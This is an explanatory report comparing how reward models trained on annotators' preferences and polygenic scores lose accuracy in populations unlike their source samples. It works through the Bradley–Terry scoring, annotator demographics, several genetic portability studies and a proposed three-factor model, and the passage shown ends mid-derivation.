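# How well reward models carry over across cultural populations: a comparison with polygenic scores

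## Reward models, polygenic scores and new populations

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how much people would prefer a response from an AI system. It learns from the choices of annotators, who read two responses to the same message and pick the one they like better. AI companies then use the scores to train public chatbots. A polygenic score predicts a human trait, such as height or the risk of heart disease, by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants.

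Reward models and polygenic scores share a weakness. Each learns from a sample of people (the source population) and is then used on other people (the target population), who may differ from the sample. Portability is how much of its accuracy the tool keeps in the target population. Oselu, Isewon and colleagues report in *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* (2026) that polygenic scores built on European data lose around 80 percent of their accuracy in African-ancestry cohorts. Their work offers a quantitative model of what might happen to reward models.

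### How annotators' choices become a reward model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, collected human preferences. A crowdworker asked the model for help with a task, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses, and continued the conversation from there. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. The researchers gave examples and a few rules, such as that lying isn't helpful, but largely left it to this pool of workers to decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

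The choices by themselves are only a record of wins and losses. To get scores out of them, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is now the default for reward models, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026). It ties the scores of two responses, r_A and r_B, to the probability that an annotator picks A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

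Suppose a user asks how to turn down a cousin's wedding invitation. Response A is a short, frank note, and response B is a longer one full of apologies. The reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.4. The gap of 1.1 gives a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)), or about 75 percent, that the annotator will pick A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, so it is 0.29 if the annotator picks A and 1.39 if the annotator picks B. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, and the gradient with respect to the gap is three times as large for an unexpected B as for an expected A.

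If 75 of every 100 annotators pick A, the pushes cancel out at this gap of 1.1, the natural logarithm of 75/25, because 75 small pushes upward balance 25 pushes downward that are three times as large. The gap therefore reflects how the annotators split. Few pairs get 100 annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, mostly used one annotator per comparison to save money. A reward model has to infer the split from many similar pairs.

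Adding 10 to both scores would not change the formula's result, so a score of 1.5 means little on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, recommends other measures, including pairwise accuracy, which is the share of two-way comparisons in which the reward model scores the annotator's chosen response higher. Random guessing would get 50 percent. The last reward model that Bai and colleagues trained got 74 percent on responses from their earliest language model and 67 percent on responses from their latest ones, where both candidates were usually good and the choice was harder.

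The formula takes a good deal for granted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions:

- Preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- A single number captures how good a response is.
- Only the gap between two numbers affects the choice.
- It makes no difference which annotator made the comparison.

The last assumption matters most for portability. Choices from Ohio and Kerala go into the same sum, and nothing in r_A shows where each came from.

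The choices also don't show why the annotators made them. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure and within a cultural context, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and some prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A reward model can learn to score length or links, which are proxy features, meaning that they accompanied the real cause of the preference in the training data.

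Once the reward model exists, it can train the language model. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Bai and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda D_{KL}$$

Here D_KL measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved, and λ was 0.001. D_KL typically stayed below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1. That is small compared with the reward difference of 1.1 between two responses when one is favored three to one, so the reward model provided nearly all of the training signal. It also scored responses to prompts that no annotator had seen. A language model had written 369,000 of the roughly 506,000 prompts in this stage.

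*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model still trained on human comparisons with the same formula, starting from a language model with 72 billion parameters.

### How a genetic study becomes a polygenic score

Human genomes are nearly identical, but they differ between people at millions of positions. Geneticists call such a position a variant and the versions of DNA found there alleles. People inherit one copy of most of the genome from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given allele. An allele's frequency is the share of all copies of that position in a population that have the allele. For example, 1,000 people have 2,000 copies of the position, and if 600 of those copies have the allele, its frequency is 30 percent.

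A genome-wide association study takes a large group of people, measures a trait in each of them, and tests the variants one at a time. Do people with more copies of this allele tend to be taller? The average difference in height per extra copy is the variant's estimated effect. The polygenic score multiplies each estimated effect by the number of copies a person carries and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_3 + \dots$$

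In an invented example, three variants change height by +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1 centimeters per copy. Someone with two copies of the first variant, one of the second and none of the third scores 0.8 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.6. Someone with none, two and one scores 0 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3. The score predicts that the first person will be 0.9 centimeters taller, other things being equal. Real scores use far more variants. PRS-CSx, a program that Oselu and colleagues review, works by default from a set of about 1.3 million.

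Many of those variants have no effect on the trait. Stretches of DNA that lie close together tend to pass from parent to child as a block, so their alleles often occur in the same people. This correlation, called linkage disequilibrium, lets one variant stand in for another. Suppose an allele adds 0.5 centimeters per copy, and an equally common neighbor has no effect but correlates with it at 0.8. A study that tests only the neighbor will estimate its effect as 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 centimeters per copy. Kachuri, Chatterjee and colleagues note in *Principles and methods for transferring polygenic risk scores across global populations* that many of the variants in polygenic scores are stand-ins of this kind. Length or web links can be similar stand-ins in a reward model.

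Heritability is the percentage of a trait's variation within one population that comes from genetic differences. It depends on the environment as well as on genes, so it is not a fixed property of the trait. If genetic differences contribute 6 units of variance and the environment contributes 4, heritability is 60 percent. In a place where diet and health care vary more, so that the environment contributes 14 units, heritability falls to 30 percent, even though the genes have the same effects. Kachuri and colleagues point out that heritability can differ by age, sex and socioeconomic status even within a fairly homogeneous population. Heritability also limits how well a polygenic score can predict a trait, because a score that uses only DNA cannot predict variation from other sources.

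Geneticists usually measure a polygenic score's accuracy with R², the squared correlation between predicted and actual values. A correlation of 0.5 gives an R² of 0.25, so the score accounts for a quarter of the variation in the trait. Relative accuracy is R² in the target population divided by R² in the source population. If R² falls from 0.25 to 0.10, relative accuracy is 40 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with pairwise accuracy, because a useless predictor has an R² of zero but still gets half of all two-way comparisons right.

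### The shared problem

Reward models and polygenic scores are both fitted to one population and then applied to others. The score gap of 1.1 between the frank note and the apologetic one was right for a pool in which 75 of 100 people chose the frank note. If only 40 of 100 people in another population would choose it, the right gap is the natural logarithm of 40/60, or about −0.4, so the apologetic note should score higher. A chatbot trained on the original scores will keep producing the response that most people in the second population like less.

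Adding a hundred thousand annotators from the same pool would make the 75 percent figure more precise, but the gap would still be wrong for the new population. Genetic studies have the same limit. A larger sample from the same population would make the estimate of the stand-in's 0.4 centimeters more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the correlation behind it holds elsewhere. Bai and colleagues put a similar condition on their own results, writing that users would prefer higher-scoring responses at the predicted rate if those users were "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution."

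### Who supplied the data

Anthropic recruited these early annotators mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and invited workers based in the United States. The researchers also tried the site's international workforce and found the data considerably worse on spot checks, though they didn't study this systematically.

A demographic survey received responses from 115 general workers and 28 "select" workers whom the researchers kept on throughout the project. Of the 115, 94 described themselves as white, three as Asian and one as Hispanic. The whole workforce was probably larger, since *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic's paper on the provocation task, also reports 115 survey responses, out of 324 workers. But roughly 20 people produced about 80 percent of the early data.

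OpenAI's pool of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT appeared more international. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 percent gave their nationality as Filipino, 22 percent as Bangladeshi and 17 percent as American. But more than 96 percent of the training data was in English, and the hiring test favored candidates whose rankings agreed with those of OpenAI's researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent agreement. The rankings of a Filipino contractor who passed that test are only weak evidence of what people in the Philippines prefer. Google had 116 people judge the safety of its LaMDA chatbot, using ratings instead of comparisons, and *LaMDA* (2022) warns that these crowdworkers might not reflect the user base. Later datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment recruited more broadly.

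Genetic studies have much larger samples, but these are just as lopsided. Corpas, Pius and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging genomics' greatest challenge*, put the European-ancestry share of participants at 86.5 percent in 2023 and 94.48 percent in September 2024. Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS*, give 90.53 percent for mid-2025. People of European descent make up roughly a sixth of the world's population. Corpas and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that 72 percent of participants came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland.

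The swings from year to year probably come more from how participants are counted than from changes in recruitment. The public database behind these shares counts a person again for every study that uses their DNA, so in 2021 it showed about 3.7 billion participants in the United Kingdom, a country of 67 million. Much of that total comes from repeated use of one sample, the roughly 425,000 white British members of the UK Biobank. Researchers regularly leave out the Biobank's 35,000 or so non-European members. The percentages are therefore a fair guide to whose data shaped the results, but they don't reliably show how many different people took part.

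### Country, language, culture and ancestry

None of these counts measures culture. Anthropic recorded ethnicity, OpenAI recorded ethnicity and nationality, and geneticists record ancestry. The same person can belong to one group by ancestry or ethnicity and another by nationality or culture. Someone whose grandparents all came from Japan may have grown up in São Paulo, speak only Portuguese, and share most of their neighbors' views on religion and family.

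Genetic ancestry describes which stretches of DNA a person inherited from which ancestors. Kachuri and colleagues distinguish it from ethnicity, a social and political identity often based on a shared language, religion or heritage, and from race, a classification that societies constructed. Labels such as "European ancestry" are shorthand. In *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, the label means that a person's genome is close to those of a European reference group. Country is a rough label too. *Monitoring diversity in genome-wide association studies* (2026) argues for recording where participants originally came from as well as where researchers recruited them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found wide disagreement in preferences about AI within each of the five countries they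 surveyed.

The comparison between reward models and polygenic scores is statistical: the arithmetic of fitting a predictor to one group and using it on another is the same whatever causes the groups to differ. The comparison does not require genes to influence which chatbot response a person likes, and ancestry is no substitute for asking people what they prefer. A frank note may suit a cousin's wedding in one place and an apologetic one in another because of upbringing, religion, manners or money.

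## Genetic studies: how much accuracy is lost, and why

Geneticists can compare predicted heights with measured ones, so they can directly measure how much accuracy a polygenic score loses in a new population. Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019) did this in *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities* for 17 traits, mostly body measurements and blood tests, using the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people in Britain. Compared with their accuracy in participants of European ancestry, scores built on European data were about 37 percent less accurate in participants of South Asian ancestry, 50 percent less accurate in those of East Asian ancestry, and 78 percent less accurate in those of African ancestry.

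These percentages describe R², which falls by a larger proportion than the correlation does. For example, if a score has an R² of 0.20 in the source population and a relative accuracy of 22 percent in the target population, its R² there is 0.044. The correlation between predicted and actual values falls by a little more than half, from 0.45 to 0.21.

These participants all lived in one country and went through the same assessments, so differences in equipment or trait definitions probably don't explain the loss. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that found the same pattern across 245 traits. Accuracy fell from one ancestry group to the next and also varied within continental groups.

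### Genetic distance as a scale

Labels such as "East Asian ancestry" sort people into separate groups, although genetic differences are gradual. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (Ding, Hou and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labels with a continuous measure, genetic distance. This is the straight-line distance between a person's genome and the center of the source sample, measured on 20 axes that capture the main ways in which genomes in that sample differ. The source sample was 371,018 white British members of the UK Biobank, and the target sample was 36,778 members of a Los Angeles biobank.

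The correlation between genetic distance and accuracy averaged −0.95 across 84 traits. Even among people of European ancestry in Los Angeles, accuracy was 14 percent lower for the tenth genetically furthest from the source sample than for the closest tenth. For height, estimated accuracy was 0.71 both for that furthest tenth and for the closest tenth of Hispanic and Latino participants, an overlap that a single figure for each group would not show.

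Ding and colleagues calculated this accuracy from a statistical model. For person i it is

$$r_i^2 = 1 - \frac{U_i}{G}$$

where G is the variance of genetic contributions to the trait, and U_i is the uncertainty about this person's contribution that remains after training. If G is 1 and U_i is 0.2, accuracy is 0.8. For someone whose genome is unlike those in the source sample, the data pin down the genetic contribution less well. If U_i is 0.6 for that person, accuracy is 0.4.

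The correlation of −0.95 is partly built into this method, since distance from the source sample largely determines U_i. The calculation also assumes that every variant has the same effect in everyone, which makes the result an upper bound on real accuracy. Ding and colleagues therefore checked the result by sorting the Los Angeles participants into bins by distance and comparing predicted with measured heights in each bin. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.92, so group-level accuracy for height does decline with distance.

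### Differences among people of the same ancestry

Accuracy also varies among people whose genetic distance is nearly the same. In *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020) studied 337,536 UK Biobank participants, all classed as white British. They chose three traits for which earlier work had led them to expect differences.

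For diastolic blood pressure, the score was about 1.15 times as accurate in women as in men, even though it was built on a sample with equal numbers of each. For body mass index, accuracy was 1.4 times as high in the youngest quarter of participants as in the oldest. For years of schooling, it was twice as high in the poorest quarter as in the richest. A schooling score built on the poorest quarter alone was less than half as accurate in the richest quarter as in the poorest. That loss is about as large as the average loss between European and East Asian ancestry.

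Linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies hardly differ between these groups, so something else must cause the loss of accuracy. A more varied environment in some groups doesn't seem to be masking the genetic differences, because heritability would then have been lowest in the groups where the trait varied most. Mostafavi and colleagues found that heritability stayed level or rose as variation increased.

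Their data fit better with effects that have the same direction in every group but are larger in some. If each relevant allele adds 0.2 units in young people and 0.1 in old people, the two sets of effects correlate perfectly, but a score will still explain less of the variation among the old if their environments vary as much as those of the young. The schooling result is harder to interpret because schooling affects adult income, so sorting people by adult circumstances also narrows the range of schooling within each group. Three hand-picked traits are not enough to establish how common such differences are, but they do show that portability depends on more than ancestry.

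### From groups to individuals

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, asked how well genetic distance predicts the error for one person. They built scores for 15 traits using data from 336,923 white British participants in the UK Biobank and tested them on 69,500 other participants. They measured group accuracy by sorting people by genetic distance into bins of 278 and calculating R² in each bin. They measured each person's error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual values.

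At the group level, the accuracy of height predictions fell steadily as genetic distance grew, as expected. But genetic distance explained only 0.51 percent of the variation in individuals' squared errors for height. An index of neighborhood deprivation explained between 0.02 and 0.53 percent, depending on the trait, and for most traits it explained more than genetic distance did.

The 0.51 percent is compatible with the correlation of −0.95 because a severe loss of accuracy in a population can have little visible effect on any one person's error. Most of that error comes from things that no polygenic score contains, such as childhood illness or diet. Suppose that a trait has a variance of 1, and that R² is 0.25 in a group near the source sample and 0.05 in an equally large group far from it, so that relative accuracy is only 20 percent. The average squared error is 0.75 in the near group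 and 0.95 in the far group, but individual squared errors range from zero to several units in both. If the errors follow a bell curve, group membership explains only about 0.7 percent of the variation in squared errors.

More surprisingly, errors grew with deprivation for 11 of the 15 traits, so a researcher who recorded only ancestry would miss a source of error about as large as ancestry. This could be partly because some traits vary more among poorer people, which would make errors larger even if the score captured the genetic effects equally well.

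The trends also differed by trait. Predictions of weight and body fat percentage were most accurate at intermediate distances. For white blood cell traits, group accuracy fell nearly to zero a short distance from the source sample. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the genetics of immunity changes quickly as populations face different diseases. To test this, they estimated the variants' effects again in the people closest to the source sample. For lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, 31.7 percent of the variants in the score now had the opposite effect. For triglycerides, a blood fat with similar heritability, only 9.6 percent did. Random error reverses some small effects in any smaller sample, but it should have affected both traits similarly.

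Whether accuracy appears to rise or fall with distance from the source sample can depend on how researchers measure it. For white blood cell count, R² dropped nearly to zero far from the source sample, while individual prediction errors became smaller. This can happen when a trait varies less in the distant group, because a guess close to the group's average is then rarely far off, even if the score adds no information.

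Results for type 2 diabetes were also mixed. Precision, the share of predicted cases that were real, stayed roughly constant at medium and large distances. Recall, the share of real cases that the score identified, rose at large distances. A clinic offering a cheap and safe treatment would care mostly about recall and see an improvement, while one offering a risky treatment would care about precision and see little change.

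### A formula for relative accuracy

The measurements show that accuracy falls, but they don't separate the causes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, derived a formula that does. With 1 for the source population and 2 for the target population, it is

$$\frac{R_2^2}{R_1^2} \approx \rho_b^2 \times \frac{h_2^2}{h_1^2} \times \left( \frac{\sum_k s_k \, \sum_j r_{jk,1}\, r_{jk,2}}{\sum_k \sum_j r_{jk,1}^2} \right)^2 \times \frac{\mathrm{var}(\mathrm{score}_1)}{\mathrm{var}(\mathrm{score}_2)}$$

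The left side is relative accuracy. On the right, k runs over the variants in the score and j over the causal variants, meaning those that affect the trait. The correlation between a variant in the score and a causal variant is r. The factor s_k compares how much variant k varies in the two populations. It is the square root of the ratio of p(1 − p) in the target population to p(1 − p) in the source population, where p is the frequency of the allele that the score counts.

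The term ρ_b is the correlation between the effects of causal variants in the two populations. If the effects are the same, ρ_b is 1 and this factor does not reduce accuracy. If ρ_b is 0.9, relative accuracy falls to 0.9², or 81 percent.

The ratio h₂²/h₁² compares heritability in the target population with heritability in the source population. If heritability is 30 percent in the target and 60 percent in the source, relative accuracy halves, because genes account for half as much of the variation the score is supposed to predict.

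The correlations r account for linkage. If a score uses one variant as a stand-in for one causal variant, the allele frequencies cancel and the last two factors reduce to the ratio of the squared correlations. In an example from Wang, Guo and colleagues, the squared correlation is 0.8 in the source population and 0.6 in the target population. The stand-in then explains 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 25 percent less of the variation in the target population, even though the causal variant and its effect are the same in both.

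Linkage differs because populations have different histories. Chromosomes exchange pieces as they pass from parent to child, which gradually breaks up old combinations of alleles. Chance and migration also make some combinations common in one place and rare in another.

Allele frequencies matter when a score has several variants, because they change how much weight each variant should get. The formula assumes that a causal variant explains the same share of the variation in the trait in both populations, so each copy of an allele has a larger effect in the population where the variant varies less.

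Take an invented score with two causal variants that matter equally, and no stand-ins. The first variant's frequency is the same in both populations. The second falls from 50 percent in the source population to about 7 percent in the target population, so p(1 − p) drops from 0.25 to about 0.0625, a quarter of its former value, and s is 0.5. Each copy of the second allele should now count for twice as much, but the score still uses the old estimate. The formula gives

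$$\left(\frac{1 + 0.5}{2}\right)^2 \times \frac{2}{1.25} = 0.90$$

so the outdated weight costs 10 percent of the accuracy.

Because the factors multiply, several moderate losses can combine into a large one. An effect correlation of 0.9, the linkage loss of 25 percent and the frequency loss of 10 percent would leave 0.81 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 55 percent of the accuracy.

### Testing the formula

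The formula is hard to apply to real traits because most of their causal variants are unknown. Wang, Guo and colleagues therefore treated a variant as possibly causal if it lay within 100,000 DNA letters of a variant in the score and had a squared correlation with it above 0.45. They chose these limits because an earlier simulation study found that about 90 percent of causal variants lay within that distance.

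A test of the method used traits simulated from the real genomes of 351,983 UK Biobank participants. The simulations treated 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 variants as causal, set ρ_b to 1 and made heritability equal in every population. The causal variants were removed from the data before the genetic study was run, so the score had to rely on variants correlated with the causal ones.

Relative accuracy was still only about 91 percent in people of South Asian ancestry, 77 percent in those of East Asian ancestry and 46 percent in those of African ancestry. A score can therefore lose more than half of its accuracy even when the trait's causes and heritability are the same. The formula predicted the average results to within about five percentage points, even when it used only the candidate variants.

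A simpler version of the formula, which treated the variants in the score as causal, overestimated relative accuracy for people of African ancestry by up to 103 percent. Differences in linkage therefore reduced accuracy more than differences in the frequencies of the score's own variants did. Larger source samples, within the tested range of 100,000 to 300,000 people, raised accuracy by the same proportion in every population, so relative accuracy did not change.

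For eight real traits, including height, cholesterol and asthma, average relative accuracy was 72 percent in South Asian ancestry, 64 percent in East Asian ancestry and 24 percent in African ancestry. Wang, Guo and colleagues then compared the observed loss with the loss that linkage and allele frequencies alone would cause. For example, if those two factors would lower relative accuracy to 70 percent and the observed figure is 40 percent, they account for 30 of the 60 points lost, or half.

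On average, differences in linkage and allele frequencies accounted for about 37 percent of the loss of accuracy for people of South Asian ancestry, 57 percent for East Asian ancestry and 86 percent for African ancestry. Most of the loss for South Asian ancestry must have other causes, such as differences in heritability or in the effects of variants. These causes may matter more in comparisons between people living on different continents, since the participants all lived in Britain and probably had more similar surroundings.

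A polygenic score can predict comparatively well in a distant population if a strong predictor varies more there. For LDL cholesterol, relative accuracy was 40 percent in African ancestry and 35 percent in South Asian ancestry, the reverse of the usual order. The researchers traced this to one variant with an unusually large effect, whose rarer allele has a frequency of 16 percent in African ancestry, compared with 3 percent in European ancestry and 4 percent in South Asian ancestry. Without that variant, relative accuracy dropped to 16 percent in African ancestry and was 37 percent in South Asian ancestry.

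### Do the causes have the same effects everywhere?

In the simulations, the researchers assumed that effects were shared. Hu, Ferreira and colleagues tested that assumption in *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* (2025) with a method called ANCHOR. It uses data from people whose chromosomes contain some segments from African ancestors and others from European ancestors.

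The researchers built polygenic scores for 53 traits using data from 343,047 white British participants. They then studied 8,003 UK Biobank participants whose ancestry averaged about 84 percent sub-Saharan African and 12 percent European. For each person, they calculated one score from the genome segments of European ancestry and another from the segments of African ancestry, and measured how much the trait rose with each score.

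In the European segments, stand-ins and causal variants are linked in the same way as in the source sample. If those segments predicted less well in people of mostly African ancestry than in white British people, the rest of the genome or the person's surroundings, not linkage, would have to be changing the effects. Hu and colleagues found almost no such change. The rise in a trait per unit of the European-segment score averaged 0.98 ± 0.07 times the rise in white British participants. Under the method's assumptions, this ratio is also the correlation between causal effects in the two groups. The African segments had only about a third of the predictive power.

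Six of the 53 traits had ratios that differed from 1, three above and three below, but none of these differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of traits tested. Two of the three ratios below 1 were for lung function.

Earlier studies often found much lower correlations between genetic effects in people of European and African ancestry. One study, also using UK Biobank data, found an average correlation of about 0.5 across 26 traits. Hu and colleagues suspect this is partly because of how those studies scaled the genetic data, though they don't claim to have settled the disagreement. Some methods divide each variant by how much it varies in a population, which can make effects that are identical per copy look different across populations.

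Their own result also leaves two questions open. The ratio equals the correlation only if effects are equally large on average in both groups, so larger effects in African ancestry could hide an imperfect correlation, though the two would be unlikely to cancel out across so many traits. The African segments also lost about two-thirds of their predictive power in the real data, but less than half for most traits in simulations with identical effects. Natural selection may explain this gap if it made the frequencies of real causal variants differ more between populations than those of the random variants in the simulations.

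The evidence for shared effects is therefore good for physical traits and blood measurements within one country. It is weaker across countries, where diets, infections and medical care differ more. The differences by age, sex and income that Mostafavi and colleagues found are compatible with effects being shared on average, as long as those differences occur in both ancestry groups.

For reward models, the equivalent finding would be that people in two countries value the same qualities in a response, but the model has learned proxy features that correlate with those qualities in only one country.

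### Behavioral traits

Schooling and smoking depend more directly on customs, laws and prices than cholesterol does, so we might expect their genetic associations to vary more from place to place. Alemu and colleagues compared such traits with physical ones, using 47 traits in the UK Biobank and 33 in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans over 50.

In the UK Biobank, average relative accuracy was 54 percent for people of South Asian ancestry, 31 percent for East Asian ancestry and 28 percent for African ancestry. In the American study, it was 23 percent for African ancestry. The paper's abstract gives different averages for these groups (51, 37 and 24 percent) without naming a sample. Its two Asian figures can only come from the UK Biobank, because the American study had too few participants of Asian ancestry to analyze.

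One of the paper's graphs omits schizophrenia, whose estimates were very imprecise, which might explain the abstract's lower South Asian and African figures. The omission can't explain the East Asian figure, because dropping one of 47 traits could raise an average of 31.5 percent to 32.2 percent at most. The figures in the main text are safer to use because they are reported with a sample and a number of traits.

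Scores for cognition and education carried over worst in the UK Biobank, with a relative accuracy of 12 percent among people of African ancestry, compared with 36 percent for blood measurements. But behavioral traits didn't consistently carry over worse than physical ones. Psychiatric traits had the highest average relative accuracy in the same group, 88 percent, though the confidence interval ran from below zero to 192 percent and most of the effect came from schizophrenia.

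*Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) provides a second test, on five smoking and drinking traits. The European source samples ranged from about 600,000 to 2.7 million people, and the target sample was 217,812 participants in All of Us, a large US health study. Average relative accuracy was 36 percent in people whose ancestry the study labels "American" (separate from European, African and East Asian), 22.5 percent in people of East Asian ancestry, and 3.8 percent in people of African ancestry. Only two of the traits had enough data in the East Asian group.

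| Study and traits | South Asian | East Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues, 17 physical traits | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| Wang, Guo and colleagues, simulated traits with shared effects | 91% | 77% | 46% |
| Wang, Guo and colleagues, 8 physical traits | 72% | 64% | 24% |
| Alemu and colleagues, blood measurements | 65% | 62% | 36% |
| Alemu and colleagues, cognition and education | 43% | 15% | 12% |
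| *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, 5 traits | – | 22.5% | 3.8% |

*Average relative accuracy of scores built on European data, by ancestry of the target population. The figures from Alemu and colleagues are for the UK Biobank.*

Besides the type of trait, the rows differ in how many variants the scores use, and the substance use figures come from another country. Alemu and colleagues make the fairest comparison, since they used the same participants and the same method for every trait. In each of the three ancestries, their confidence intervals for blood measurements don't overlap with those for cognition and education.

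The substance use study also applied the formula. Linkage and allele frequencies accounted for 84 percent of the loss in African ancestry, nearly the same share as for physical traits. Those two factors alone would have left a relative accuracy of 19.3 percent, but the observed figure was 3.8 percent, so other causes removed four-fifths of what remained. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a cause can account for a small share of the lost percentage points and still reduce accuracy by a large proportion.

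Alemu and colleagues calculated that differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies alone would leave relative accuracy at about 79 percent in East Asian ancestry, but the observed average was 31 percent. Other causes therefore removed more than half of the remaining accuracy.

Those causes are still uncertain. Differences in heritability explained little of the loss for most of the substance use traits. Alemu and colleagues could account for nearly all of the loss for height in people of African ancestry when they added heritability to the calculation, but their estimates for most other traits were too imprecise to use. The main remaining candidates are differences in causal effects and in environments.

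Some of the loss may also come from associations in the source population that the alleles themselves don't cause. A standard genetic study compares unrelated people, so an allele's estimated effect can include the effects of things that accompany it, such as the home that parents with that allele provide. Studies within families largely avoid this, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies a child inherits. When Alemu and colleagues used effects estimated within families, relative accuracy for body mass index in people of African ancestry rose from 5 to 34 percent. Body mass index was the only one of 24 traits with a clear improvement, and another team found no gain for it in two American samples.

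A score can miss some causal variants because they are rare in the population it was built on. An allele of the gene *ALDH2* that strongly affects how the body processes alcohol is common in people of East Asian ancestry and extremely rare elsewhere. In the substance use study, a drinking score built on East Asian data and tested on East Asian participants far outperformed every other drinking score, mainly because it included this variant.

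Ding and colleagues describe a similar gap for neutrophils, another type of white blood cell. A variant strongly associated with neutrophil counts in African ancestry is so rare in white British people that the score left it out. As genetic distance increased, the score rose while actual neutrophil counts fell. A larger white British sample would barely correct this, because hardly anyone in it would carry the variant.

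## Theory: the same calculation for reward models

The genetic formula splits a loss of accuracy into factors that geneticists can study separately, and a similar calculation is possible for reward models. The three-factor model below is this report's own. The derivation goes from how one annotator chooses, to a reward model's accuracy in one population, to a comparison of two populations.

### From one choice to relative accuracy

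Take two candidate responses to the same prompt, such as the frank and the apologetic replies to the cousin's wedding invitation. Let u be how much more a population likes the frank note on average. Each annotator also has a personal leaning, e, which covers individual taste as well as mood and carelessness. The annotator's own preference is

$$d = u + e$$

and the annotator picks the frank note whenever d is above zero. If e follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then 75 percent of people pick the frank note when u is about 0.67. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identify this description of noisy choices as the Thurstone–Mosteller model. After rescaling, it gives nearly the same probabilities as the Bradley–Terry formula.

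Some pairs have a clear favorite and others split the population, so u varies from pair to pair. The share of common preference, c, is the fraction of the variance in d that comes from u:

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{var}(u)}{\mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(e)}$$

If u and e vary equally, c is 0.5.

A reward model's input contains the prompt and the responses but nothing about the annotator. The gap between its two scores, m, can therefore correlate with u but not with e. If the correlation between m and u is t, then the correlation between m and d is R = t√c, so R² = t²c.

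Now add a target population. Its shared utility, u₂, has a correlation of ρ with the source population's shared utility, u₁. Whatever u₁ does not predict in u₂ is specific to the target. The calculation depends on one assumption: the reward model's errors, meaning the part of m that u₁ does not predict, are unrelated to what is specific to the target. The reward model then predicts the target's preferences only as far as it tracks the source's, and the correlation between m and u₂ is ρt₂. Here t₂ is how well the model tracks source utility on the target population's prompts, and t₁ is how well it does so on the source population's prompts. Dividing the target's R² by the source's gives

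$$\frac{R_2^2}{R_1^2} = \rho^2 \times \frac{c_2}{c_1} \times \left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)^2$$

Each factor has a counterpart in the formula of Wang, Guo and colleagues.

| Factor for reward models | Genetic counterpart | Data needed to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| ρ², the squared correlation of the two shared utilities | ρ_b², the squared correlation of causal effects | Both populations judge the same pairs |
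| c₂/c₁, the ratio of the shares of common preference | h₂²/h₁², the ratio of heritabilities | Several people in each population judge each pair |
| (t₂/t₁)², the squared ratio of how well the model tracks source utility | The terms for linkage and allele frequencies | Source annotators judge the target population's prompts |

ρ corresponds only loosely to ρ_b. Geneticists compare effects variant by variant, while ρ compares total preferences over a set of pairs, so ρ depends on what people ask about. Two populations that weigh honesty and politeness differently may still agree about which spreadsheet formula is better. Squaring ρ also removes its sign. If ρ were −0.2, ρ² would be 0.04, but the reward model would be wrong more often than right.

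Like heritability, the share of common preference limits accuracy and depends on circumstances. Rushed annotators make more careless choices, which raises the variance of e and lowers c, even if nobody's tastes have changed.

Proxy features affect the tracking factor. Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length, and length correlates at 0.80 with source utility on the source population's prompts. If that correlation falls to 0.72 on the target population's prompts, perhaps because long answers to them contain more padding, the tracking factor is (0.72/0.80)², or 0.81.

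### Converting R² into pairwise accuracy

Annotators reveal only the sign of d, so researchers usually report pairwise accuracy instead of R². We can convert one into the other if we assume that m and d are jointly normal with mean zero. They then behave like a random point's projections onto two arrows that share a starting point and are separated by an angle whose cosine is R. The projections have opposite signs only if the point lies in one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle.

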